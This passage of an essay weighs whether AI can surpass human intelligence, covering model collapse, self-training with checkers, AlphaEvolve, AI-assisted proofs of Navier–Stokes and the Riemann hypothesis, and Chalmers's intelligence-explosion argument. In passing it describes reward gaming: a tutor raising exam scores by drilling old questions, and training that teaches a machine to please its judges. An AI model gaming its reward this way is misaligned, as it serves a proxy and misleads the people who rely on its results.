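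Whether a solution counts as new also depends on how rare it was before training. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to practically every possible text, so training could never produce anything new if "new" meant previously impossible. By that standard AlphaZero learned nothing either, because its untrained network could have played any of its later games by chance. Suppose a problem requires 20 correct decisions. A base model that gets each one right 10% of the time will solve it about once in 10²⁰ attempts. If practice on easier problems raises each probability to 90%, the model will succeed about one time in eight (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). Even if this is called an improvement in reliability, nobody could have found the solution by sampling from the base model.

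The experiments support the modest conclusion that ordinary training mostly makes known solutions more reliable. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise distinguishes this effect from preserving rare solutions and discovering new ones. The experiments do not support a general ceiling. Yue and colleagues attribute the limits they found to current methods rather than to reinforcement learning itself, and expect that longer training and more interaction with an environment may help. Their largest model had 32 billion parameters, and most of the later studies used models with four to eight billion, so the results may not carry over to much larger models trained for much longer. Open problems that machines have solved are a more direct test, because no person could have supplied the answers.

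### What happens without a check

AlphaZero learns from its own games, but the rules determine which side won. A model that learns from its own output can get steadily worse if nothing separates the good output from the bad. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with a 125-million-parameter language model. The researchers fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, had it generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and continued for several generations.

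The researchers measured the models by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real text reduced it from 115 to 34. The models trained only on generated text scored 20 to 28 points worse. Later models overproduced text that was probable under the first model, and also began to produce text that the first model would never have generated. They call this process *model collapse*.

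Rare material disappears first. A word that makes up one in 200 words of a text has about a 61% chance of being absent from a random sample of 100 words. If it is absent and the next model learns only from that sample, that model will never use the word, and no later model can recover it.

A bell curve is the simplest case to calculate. Draw 100 numbers from the curve, fit a new bell curve to them, draw 100 numbers from the new curve, and repeat. The variance measures how widely the numbers spread around their average. A sample lies slightly closer to its own average than to the true one, so its variance comes out slightly too small. With 100 numbers, the expected variance is 99% of the previous curve's. After 100 rounds, the average is

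0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or about 37% of the original variance. If the first curve described people's heights with a standard deviation of 10 cm, this would correspond to about 6 cm.

Statisticians can correct the bias by dividing by 99 instead of 100 when they calculate the variance. The average variance over many runs then stays at 100% of its original value, but in a typical run it still falls to about 36% after 100 rounds. A few runs with very large variance keep the average up, like the lucky gamblers in Peters's example. Shumailov and colleagues prove that even with this correction, the variance eventually goes to zero.

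The variance shrinks more slowly with larger samples. With a million numbers per round, the uncorrected variance would fall by only about 0.01% in 100 rounds. Real models can lose variety faster than this, because they do not fit their data perfectly and developers often favour the models' more probable outputs. Shumailov and colleagues generated text by searching for probable continuations, which may have sped up the loss in their experiment.

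### Keeping real data and filtering the rest

Keeping some of the original data greatly reduces collapse. When Shumailov and colleagues included a random 10% of the real text in each generation's training data, performance declined only slightly. New human text or measurements of the world can have the same effect.

The other remedy is to filter the output. If a model solves 30% of a set of problems and a checker removes every wrong answer, the next model can learn from only correct answers, even though the previous model produced all of them. The checker adds information only by judging answers right or wrong, as wins and losses did for Ashby's chess machine.

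When a model learns from its own attempts, the checker that selects which answers to train on has to be very accurate on hard problems. Suppose the model gets the right answer once in 1,000 attempts, and the checker accepts 1% of wrong answers. It will accept about ten wrong answers for every right one, and training on them would mostly teach the model to produce wrong answers that pass the check. On an easier problem that the model gets right half the time, only about 1% of the accepted answers would be wrong. A checker can therefore be accurate enough to bring a model up to a certain level but not to take it further.

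Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, use the mathematics of self-training to argue against an intelligence explosion that relies on generated text alone. Suppose one model produces text with probabilities *Q*, and its successor, with probabilities *R*, learns only to predict that text. The successor's average penalty is

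H(*Q*) + D(*Q*‖*R*)

H(*Q*) is the entropy of the first model's output, which the successor cannot change. D(*Q*‖*R*) measures how far the two models differ and is zero only when they are identical, so perfect training produces an exact copy. If training is imperfect, the successor differs from the first model, but nothing in the penalty makes it better, and learning from finite samples tends to reduce variety, as with the bell curve.

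Zenil and colleagues call their thesis narrower than a universal impossibility theorem, although people sometimes cite this type of argument as proof that self-improvement must fail. They also correct the stronger claim that each generation needs some minimum share of outside data. In an idealised model with unlimited samples, they mix real data into each round. If real data make up half of the first round, a third of the second, a quarter of the third and so on, only 1% of the original error remains after 99 rounds, even though the share of real data approaches zero. If the shares fall faster, as a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, about half of the error never goes away.

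They also accept that a model can improve through self-play, or through training with a proof checker or a timer that measures how fast a program runs. In such cases, people may have written almost none of the data, but the test of success is independent of the model. According to Zenil and colleagues, a machine that keeps improving must build explicit hypotheses, such as programs or equations, and test them. They allow that a neural network could do this. Their argument, like the data processing inequality, applies to a system that is cut off from outside evidence, so it does not put a ceiling on a machine that can run experiments.

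A model might also check its own answers. This can help when checking an answer is easier than producing one, as with the factors of 8,051. But a model that has learned a false statement may both produce it and mark it correct, and training would then reinforce the mistake.

### The Era of Experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, want to extend the approach beyond games and mathematics. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that a new generation of AI agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning "predominantly from experience". These agents would act in the world over long periods and receive rewards based on measurable results. A fitness assistant might learn from its user's heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results.

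In a talk reported in NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), Sutton showed a video of an infant crawling around and examining toys. He argued that people generate new knowledge by trying things, and that language models trained on human text still could not do this. According to the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026), Silver has since left DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence, with a reported one billion dollars of initial funding.

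The main objection is that most human work has no quick, reliable score. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess. At one trial a day, that many trials would take about 120,000 years, and some results, like those of an economic policy, take years to appear. A company that chose the wrong strategy cannot try another under the same conditions. Other work has no agreed score. Readers disagree about which of two novels is better, and later generations may judge them differently.

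Measurable results can also differ from what people want, as Wiener warned. A tutor, for example, can raise exam results by drilling old questions. Silver and Sutton suggest that people's feedback could adjust the rewards when this happens. That would help with failures people notice. Zenil and colleagues point out that researchers in open-ended science may not know in advance which quantities to measure, so no fixed score can guide them.

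Simulation can let a machine run trials with fewer resources, but only to the extent that the simulation is accurate, as Ashby saw in the 1950s. Machines can also pool their experience. If 10,000 copies of a program each work for a day and share what they learn, they collect about 27 years of experience. This gives them an advantage over people in work that can be done in parallel, such as answering customers' questions, but it does not shorten a ten-year clinical trial.

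Where nothing else can score a machine's attempts, people can judge them. People can often recognise good work that they could not have produced, as when a reader who could never write a great novel knows one when she reads it. A machine trained on their judgements could therefore surpass their own work. Once the judges can no longer tell better from worse, however, further training would only teach the machine to please them.

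People also lack reliable scores that are easy to get. A doctor sees few patients with a rare disease and often never learns which treatment would have worked best. The objection therefore does not show that machines must stop at human level. But machines cannot count on the enormous number of clear results that made AlphaZero possible, so they will have to learn more from each result. People now seem better at this, since a chess grandmaster needs only a tiny fraction of AlphaZero's 44 million games. Pretraining may narrow the gap, because a model that has read about earlier attempts does not have to start with random moves.

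## Can a model trained on existing knowledge discover something new?

A model that has read about earlier attempts can avoid repeating them, but it may also learn to expect more of the same. Felin and Holweg argue in *Theory Is All You Need* (2024) that language models look backward because they learn only from what people have already written. They consider such models useful for many things but unable to generate new knowledge or solve new problems. Someone could hold this view and still accept that a model can outperform its sources. A model might outscore every one of its sources on an exam without discovering anything, because somebody already knows the answers to exam questions.

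### Powered flight

Felin and Holweg use the aeroplane as their main example. They use the term "data-belief symmetry" for the common view that rational people should believe a claim only as strongly as the evidence supports it. They argue that anyone who followed this rule in 1900 would have given up on flying machines.

The evidence for human flight looked bad. The scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out in 1888 that no bird heavier than 50 pounds can fly, and that the heaviest fliers, such as turkeys and bustards, have trouble getting off the ground. The physicist Lord Kelvin declared heavier-than-air flying machines impossible. The German gliding pioneer Otto Lilienthal died trying to fly in 1896, and in 1903 the scientist Samuel Langley failed in front of a large audience. That year *The New York Times* estimated that success would take one million to ten million years, but the Wright brothers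 flew nine weeks after Langley's failure.

According to Felin and Holweg, the Wright brothers succeeded because they believed more than the evidence supported. The brothers chose their experiments based on this belief, and the experiments produced data that nobody had before. Felin and Holweg argue that a model that learns associations from existing data cannot do this.

The example of flight supports only a weaker conclusion, that a careful reader in 1903 might have thought powered flight unlikely to come soon but had no good reason to think it impossible. Birds prove that something heavier than air can fly. People had proposed flying machines for centuries, so the idea was not new in 1903, and the writing of the day included enthusiasts as well as sceptics. A model trained on that writing would also have learned from Lilienthal, who made about 2,000 glides and published his measurements.

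Testing an idea that is probably wrong can also make sense. Suppose a researcher has 100 unrelated ideas, each with a 1% chance of working. If she tests them all, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, even though she was right to doubt each one. Whether the tests are worthwhile depends on the time and money each one takes and the value of a success. A language model can supply such ideas because a user can ask it to argue for claims that contradict most of its sources.

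Felin and Holweg admit that they chose the example of the Wright brothers "opportunistically", knowing that the brothers' belief in powered flight had turned out to be right. People who tried to build perpetual motion machines also believed more than the evidence supported. The difference is that the Wrights' machine worked when they tried it. A model can test its ideas the same way if it can run experiments or ask people to run them. *Theory Is All You Need* also relies heavily on the differences between how people and machines think, but *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) warns that merely pointing to these differences can lead people to underestimate what machines can do.

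### Language models as a cultural technology

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, describe language models as a way for people to use what others have learned. They compare the models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, and think it is a mistake to treat them mainly as intelligent agents. Shalizi (2025), a statistician and coauthor of the article, calls the models a new form of information retrieval. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), he and Farrell liken them to libraries and languages as well as markets.

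On this view, models pass on what people know but don't make discoveries themselves. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist who studies how children learn, worked with Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy to compare people and models on small problems of invention. In one, the task was to draw a circle without a compass. A ruler is more closely associated with a compass, but a teapot with a round base is more useful because one can trace around it. Children and adults picked the useful object more often than the models of the time did.

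The comparison with libraries fits much of what people do with chatbots, but it does not set a limit on discovery, because some technologies on the list produce knowledge that nobody had before. In a market, for example, the price of coffee can reflect both a frost in Brazil and a strike at a European port, even if no single trader knows about both. A system can also find a proof or a drug without being an agent with motives of its own.

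### New findings from known facts

Human discoveries draw on existing knowledge too. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each arrived at the idea of natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus on how populations outgrow their food supply. The Wright brothers' aeroplane combined a petrol engine, bicycle chains, and what they had learned from Otto Lilienthal and from their own wind tunnel. If a new combination of known ideas counts as a discovery when a person makes it, it should also count when a machine does.

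The information scientist Don Swanson made a medical discovery in 1986 by reading published papers. Some reported that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn cold and numb, tend to have unusually thick blood. Others reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily. Swanson found no paper that connected the two findings, and he suggested fish oil as a treatment. A small clinical trial later gave the idea some support. A language model that can combine facts from different experts could do the same with far more literature.

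A million findings can form about 500 billion pairs, but nearly all of those pairs are useless, so someone still has to pick out the few worth testing in a clinical trial.

A sceptic may answer that the greatest discoveries introduce a new idea instead of combining old ones. The usual example is Albert Einstein's general relativity, which explains gravity as the curvature of space and time. Einstein took the mathematics of curved spaces from earlier work by Bernhard Riemann and others, but nobody before him had used it to explain gravity this way. People can disagree about how much of this was recombination, so an experiment would be more useful.

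### A model that has never heard of general relativity

According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis has proposed training an AI system only on what people knew up to 1911, then testing whether it could arrive at general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis would accept success as a sign of AGI.

General relativity is a good choice because the answer is easy to check. By 1911 astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit slowly turns, by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts. Simon Newcomb, who was also one of the sceptics about flight, had calculated this figure in 1882. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.) In general relativity, the extra turn per orbit, in radians, is

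6π*GM* / [*c*²*a*(1 − *e*²)]

where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* the mass of the Sun, *c* the speed of light, *a* half the longest diameter of the orbit, and *e* a measure of how far the orbit is from a circle. For Mercury this comes to about 0.1035 arcseconds. Mercury completes about 415 orbits a century, and 415 × 0.1035 ≈ 43. A model that derived this formula from general principles, without adjusting anything to fit Mercury, would hardly have done so by luck.

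Making the test fair would be much harder. Later knowledge can leak into the training text because new editions of old books have modern introductions and libraries sometimes record the wrong date. The tester can also leak it, since a question like "Could gravity be the curvature of space and time?" gives away most of the answer. And failure would not mean much, because nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too.

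A model with an early cut-off also has much less to learn from. In 2025 researchers at the University of Zurich and elsewhere announced Ranke-4B, a family of four-billion-parameter models trained on about 80 billion tokens of historical text, with several cut-off dates, the earliest in 1913. Felin and Holweg estimate that the latest models of early 2024 were trained on 13 trillion tokens, about 160 times as many. Ranke-4B's developers intended it for studying how people thought in the past, not for making discoveries. Even its earliest cut-off is slightly too late for Hassabis's test, because Einstein and Marcel Grossmann published an outline of general relativity in 1913. No model seems to have passed the test yet.

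A broader test would ask about many later discoveries, mixed with bold claims from the same period that turned out to be false, so that a model couldn't score well by endorsing every bold claim. Testers can avoid leaks by asking questions with no known answer, but they then have to check whether the model's answer is right and whether somebody had in fact already found it.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, works on problems for which a program can score the answer. It pairs language models with such a program:

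1. A person writes a simple program that solves the problem, perhaps badly, and a test that gives any such program a score.
2. The software picks some of the better programs so far and has a language model suggest changes to them.
3. The software runs and scores each new program, stores it, and goes back to the second step.

This is close to Ashby's scheme for a chess machine, but it replaces random variation with a language model's suggestions, which are far more likely to be useful.

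One problem was to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (tables of numbers) with as few multiplications as possible. The standard method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 × 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 grid of 2 × 2 blocks, so using his method on the grid and again within the blocks takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers.

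The researchers chose the problem, and anyone can check the answer by expanding the algebra. The answer's novelty needs qualifying, because Abraham Waksman had published a method with 46 multiplications in 1970. His method depends on *a* × *b* being equal to *b* × *a*, which is true of numbers but not of matrices, so nobody can apply it to blocks to speed up the multiplication of larger matrices, as one can with Strassen's.

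DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 other mathematical problems, many of them suggested by the mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao. It matched the best known result in about three quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth. These discoveries were small, but they were not in the language models' training data.

### Open problems left by Erdős

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and many are still open. A problem may be listed as open only because the people who keep the list don't know of a solution. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of Erdős's problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about the problems, explained that the model had found solutions in published papers, which he had not known about. Finding them was useful, but mathematicians had already solved the problems.

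In September 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI released a set of 68 open Erdős problems as part of FrontierMath, its collection of difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, or about 3%, within a fixed budget. Announcements of solved problems rarely include the failures, so a set chosen in advance gives a better idea of how often a model succeeds. A model can do better with a larger budget, as OpenAI showed in the same month.

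### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether the equations allow a smoothly moving fluid to develop a singularity, a point at which the motion stops being smooth. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented a proof that a singularity can occur.

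OpenAI heard rumours on 1 September that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, and set an unreleased model to work on all six that remained. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) describes how the company went from about 100 copies of the model to as many as 10,000, which exchanged 2.7 million messages in 88 hours. Running 10,000 copies for that long would equal about 100 years of continuous work by a single copy. In the proof, a smooth outside force sets a resting fluid in motion, and a vortex then spins faster and faster as its core shrinks. The Clay Institute allows such a force in two of its four versions of the Navier-Stokes problem, and OpenAI claims to have settled those two.

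OpenAI also published the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports a consensus among mathematicians that the proof is correct. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) more cautiously says that the problem has "apparently been settled" and that the evaluation will be deliberately unhurried.

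It is disputed whether the ideas were new. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on closely related problems for nearly a year, with help from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Buckmaster told NPR that he thinks OpenAI knew more about their approach than it admitted. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before publication, but The Pioneer reports that the company cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. No one had published a full proof before, so at least part of OpenAI's result was new. Nobody outside the company can say how much the result drew on the two mathematicians' work.

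Gómez-Serrano told NPR that mathematicians can't yet learn much from the 166-page paper because it doesn't explain which parts matter. This is a serious criticism of the paper's value to mathematics, but a proof can be new and correct even if readers struggle to learn from it.

### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each family answers one problem, OpenAI published results for about 9% of the problems. The average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive chatbot service, so most of the results took far less computing than the Navier–Stokes proof.

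Many, but not all, of the manuscripts come with a proof in Lean. OpenAI withdrew three the next day, after finding a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. It also revised 14 more, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports, correcting proofs in some and citations or the statements of results in others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative as saying that OpenAI released about half of the results without full verification. An independent group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release said that the release contains solutions to hundreds of open questions, but did not endorse the findings.

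As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a count of how many manuscripts outsiders have confirmed. A Lean proof can show that a result is correct, but a person still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem and that nobody had solved it before. Many of the results are probably right and new, but any one without a formal proof may be wrong.

One of the best-known claims is that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the prime numbers, is never zero at points whose first coordinate is greater than 7/8. The manuscript's claim was out of date within seven weeks.

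### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function takes a point on a plane and returns another. In 1859 Riemann proposed that every point where it gives zero, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, has a first coordinate of exactly 1/2. If he was right, the number of primes below any given size stays as close as possible to a known estimate. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof, written as 17 million lines of Lean code, that he had worked out with Anthropic's model Claude.

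A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly this statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Two of the checkers have themselves been proven unable to accept a false proof, assuming the usual axioms of set theory. The result also implies that the claim about 7/8 is true, but it does not show that the argument in OpenAI's manuscript is sound.

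The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award the prize, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Its president said the rules predate AI. The Estonian commentator Kristjan Port explains in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi* that the rules require publication in a peer-reviewed journal and two years of scrutiny.

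Alpöge and Claude together produced the first proof of the hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work toward a simpler version of the problem he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps, including the length of a crucial chain of mathematical transformations. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts it had worked out. He works for the company that makes Claude, so his praise should be treated with some caution. Still, he knew too little of this mathematics to have supplied the whole proof himself, and the checkers accepted the proof.

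On the same day, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper claiming that a fluid can develop a singularity with no outside force, which would go further than OpenAI's result. The paper depends on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released, and no one outside the team had reported checking it.

Felin and Holweg's claim that a language model cannot solve new problems is hard to maintain after this. A defender could correctly reply that these systems do more than predict text, since they have also learned by reinforcement and can test their attempts with a proof checker. But the defender would then be conceding that a system built around a language model can make discoveries. The defender could also point out that people chose the problems. Asking a good question is part of discovery, and mathematicians worked on Riemann's for 167 years. A machine could be better than every mathematician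 at finding proofs while people still came up with the questions.

### Discoveries that a program cannot check

Mathematics is also unusual because a solver can work from axioms, without new observations. In biology, nobody can deduce what an enzyme does from a list of axioms, and no proof checker like Lean can certify a claim about it.

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, Reuters reported. *The New York Times* then reported that a research group in Copenhagen claimed it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If this is right, people had chosen the subject long before Claude worked on it, and some researchers already knew about the system. Claude may still have contributed something of its own, but working out who deserves credit for what would require a record of what the researchers told it and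 when. The finished result looks the same whoever had the idea, and laboratory experiments can show only whether the biology is right.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, avoided this problem by using research questions from two unpublished projects, whose answers the models could not have read. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering and produced a paper on each question. The original researchers, who had chosen the questions, judged both papers and rejected them. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions gave similar results. Even if the agents had succeeded, their findings would not have been new to the researchers, who had already done the work.

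Two papers are a small sample, and researchers may prefer answers that resemble their own, but the result fits the rest of the record. The agents could write and run the experiments, where a program checks whether the code works. They had no such check on whether an experiment answered the question or whether the conclusion was worth publishing. The newest models are stronger than the ones in this study, but they will have to make these judgements too.

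## How much room is there above human intelligence?

A machine can discover something new and still be only slightly better than people, who might have found the same thing a year later. People who argue for a ceiling expect machines to get little further than this, because they think human intelligence is already close to the most that is possible or useful.

### Neurons and computer chips

One reason to expect more room is that computers have much faster parts than brains and can be much larger. These figures are approximate:

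| | Human brain | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest signals | 120 metres a second | 200 million metres a second in optical fibre |
| Steps a basic part can take | up to 1,000 a second | several billion a second |
| Power | 20 watts | 100 million watts or more in a large data centre |
| Memory | 100 trillion connections between neurons | as much as the owner can afford |
| Time to pass on everything learned | decades of teaching, and never complete | minutes |

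A signal needs at least a thousandth of a second to cross the brain. Light in an optical fibre travels more than 200 kilometres in that time, so a machine that wide could pass signals between its parts as quickly as a brain does. Brain size is also limited because a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis and because the brain already uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. Neither limit applies to a data centre. AI models are also easy to copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored in two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a connection carrying 100 billion bits a second can transfer in under three minutes.

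A machine with faster parts than the brain would not necessarily be more intelligent. A neuron does much more than a transistor because it combines signals from thousands of other neurons, and billions of neurons work at the same time. In 2020 the researcher Joseph Carlsmith estimated that 10¹⁵ operations a second would probably be enough to match the brain, though he thought the true figure could plausibly be a hundred times lower or higher. A single advanced AI chip can now do about 10¹⁵, but the quality of its answers still depends on the program it runs.

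Fast parts don't always make a fast system. A large language model's chips switch millions of times faster than neurons, but the model may need hundreds of billions of operations for each token. At 100 tokens a second, or about 75 words, it writes only about 30 times as fast as a person talks.

### From human level to far beyond it

In 2010, Chalmers gave an argument that does not depend on comparing parts. He uses "AI" to mean a machine at least as intelligent as an average person.

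1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, a system far beyond that.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++.

Every step assumes that no disaster, shortage or deliberate decision prevents it, and Chalmers allows centuries for the whole process.

Chalmers supports the second step by arguing that people will probably create AI by an *extendible method*, one they can easily improve to make more intelligent systems. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but it is not extendible, because parents cannot improve the process to produce a genius. Copying a brain into a computer is not obviously extendible either, since a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution do seem extendible. If the first AI were a copied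 brain, Chalmers expects it would help people find an extendible method.

This does not settle the matter, because a method counts as extendible only if improving it gives a more intelligent system. Someone who thinks humans already have the maximum possible intelligence will say that every method stops being extendible at our level. Chalmers accepts that this reply is possible but finds it implausible. Board games provide some evidence for his view. The methods that brought Go programs to the level of the best human players continued to improve them beyond that level.

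In the third step, each system designs a better one. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th will be more than 100 times as intelligent as the system that started the series. The argument assumes what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. It also depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers notes that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on some other, such as a logarithmic one, so the scale has to fit what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

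Chalmers lists three groups of obstacles:

- *Structural obstacles.* People may be near the upper limit, may be unable to build anything better than themselves, or may find that each improvement leads to a smaller one.
- *Correlation obstacles.* Machines may get better and better at designing machines without getting better at anything else that people care about.
- *Manifestation obstacles.* War, lack of resources, or a decision not to continue may stop people or machines from doing what they could do.

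Chalmers thinks a decision not to continue is the most likely of these. Such a decision would not be evidence for a ceiling, because it would not show that further progress was impossible.

He also considers whether people might be at a local maximum, like a hiker on a small hill who can reach a higher one only by first going down. He thinks this is less likely when a design can vary in a great many ways, because every small change would have to make the design worse. Designers can also skip the small steps and move straight to a very different design. Aircraft engineers, for example, did not have to start with a bird and improve it gradually.

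### Prinz's objection

The philosopher Prinz (2013), in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, objects that this argument proves "both too much and too little". He borrows Bostrom's simulation argument. If superintelligent beings are likely to arise, they will probably simulate many worlds with people in them, and simulated people will far outnumber the rest. In that case, we are probably simulated ourselves, and the superintelligence that Chalmers predicts already exists. Prinz adds that our creators would probably destroy us before we built something that could threaten them. According to Awret's (2012) summary of the dilemma in *Introduction*, either we live in a simulation and the intelligence explosion has already happened, or we don't and it never will.

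Chalmers has some sympathy with Bostrom's argument but doubts that our creators would step in. Scientists often leave simulations running overnight and look only at the final statistics. Superintelligent beings might run millions of worlds this way, with precautions to keep anything from escaping, and would then have no reason to stop ours. Prinz also suggests that disease, weapons or environmental damage might destroy us first. Chalmers replies that his conclusion assumes no such disaster.

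Even if Prinz is right, his objection does not support an upper limit on intelligence, because creators who could simulate our whole world would be far more intelligent than we are.

### Does "smarter than humans" mean anything?

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on his blog The Technium, that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and nobody can rank a squirrel, a parrot, an octopus and a whale by intelligence. Kelly thinks that machines will likewise differ from us without being above us.

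Kelly is probably right that no single number captures intelligence, but we can compare two athletes without reducing athletics to one number. If one runs faster, jumps higher and throws further than the other, she is the better athlete whatever weight we give to each event. A machine that outperformed every person at science, planning, persuasion and a long list of other abilities would be smarter than humans in the same way. Kelly writes that machines already exceed us in some dimensions, so he accepts the comparison for one ability at a time.

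Chalmers also has a version of his argument that does not depend on the concept of intelligence. It requires only some ability, such as programming, that helps a system create other systems with more of that ability. If better programmers can also write better software for diagnosing disease, diagnosis will improve along with programming. Whether other abilities would also improve is an open question, though Chalmers finds this more plausible for science than for happiness.

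Kelly predicts that no single machine will do everything better than we do, because every design involves trade-offs. He points out that machines as a group have beaten human bodies at running, lifting and cutting, yet no single machine can beat an average person at everything a body does. But such trade-offs restrict a vehicle more than a computer, which can switch between specialised programs.

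He also asks, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" Every known physical quantity is finite, he argues, so intelligence must be finite too. This may be true, but a finite limit can be far above the human level. The speed of light, for example, is a finite limit, and it is about 24 million times the speed of the fastest human sprinter.

There is also some reason to doubt that the limit is close. Evolution was limited to slow neurons and a small skull, and people began building civilisations very recently by evolutionary standards. The AI researcher Drew McDermott doubts much of Chalmers's argument, but according to Chalmers, he too would be surprised if the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation were also the maximum possible.

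In Edge's *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, Chalmers describes the hundred billion or so human minds that have existed as a tiny corner of the space of possible minds. The size of that space proves little by itself. Noughts and crosses has a great many possible strategies, but none can beat a player who makes no mistakes. Chess and Go programs strengthen the argument by showing that better designs exist, though only for two narrow abilities.

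### Does the environment set the limit?

François Chollet, the creator of the machine-learning library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay, "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion", that a brain is only one part of an intelligent system, which also includes the body, other people and culture. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes Chollet's summary that our environment, not our brain, is currently the bottleneck. On this view, a better brain in the same surroundings would achieve little more.

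History gives this some support, since people with much the same brains have lived in caves and landed on the Moon. We differ from our ancestors mostly in what Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, call "techne". They distinguish an individual's intelligence from techne, which is a more general ability to solve problems, for example with the help of technology.

But brains matter too. In the 1940s and 1950s, the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki in their home as they would a child. She learned to say about four words. If the environment were the only limit, she should have learned to talk as a child does. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, made a similar comparison in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had criticised people who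 think of intelligence as an almost supernatural power to shape one's surroundings. MIRI replied that this is "a good description of a human from the perspective of a chimpanzee".

A machine can also have a body and a culture. When critics raised the same points about his own argument, Chalmers replied that if a body and a society are essential to intelligence, engineers can give the machine a robot body and put it among other intelligent systems. Language models already start with a large part of human culture.

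Chollet's other main point was that minds are specialised. He said that the human brain has built-in expectations of a body with grasping hands, a mouth that sucks and eyes in a moving head (quoted in the online magazine Mind Matters, 2018). He doubted that a human brain could cope in an octopus's body. He also appealed to the no free lunch theorem, but a reader's reply headed *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* notes that the theorem matters only if all data are equally likely.

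Even if Chollet is right, his argument limits only how fast intelligence can grow. Mind Matters reports that he expects intelligence to keep increasing at a linear pace as civilisation and AI advance, and anything that increases linearly eventually passes any fixed level.

### Are people specialists?

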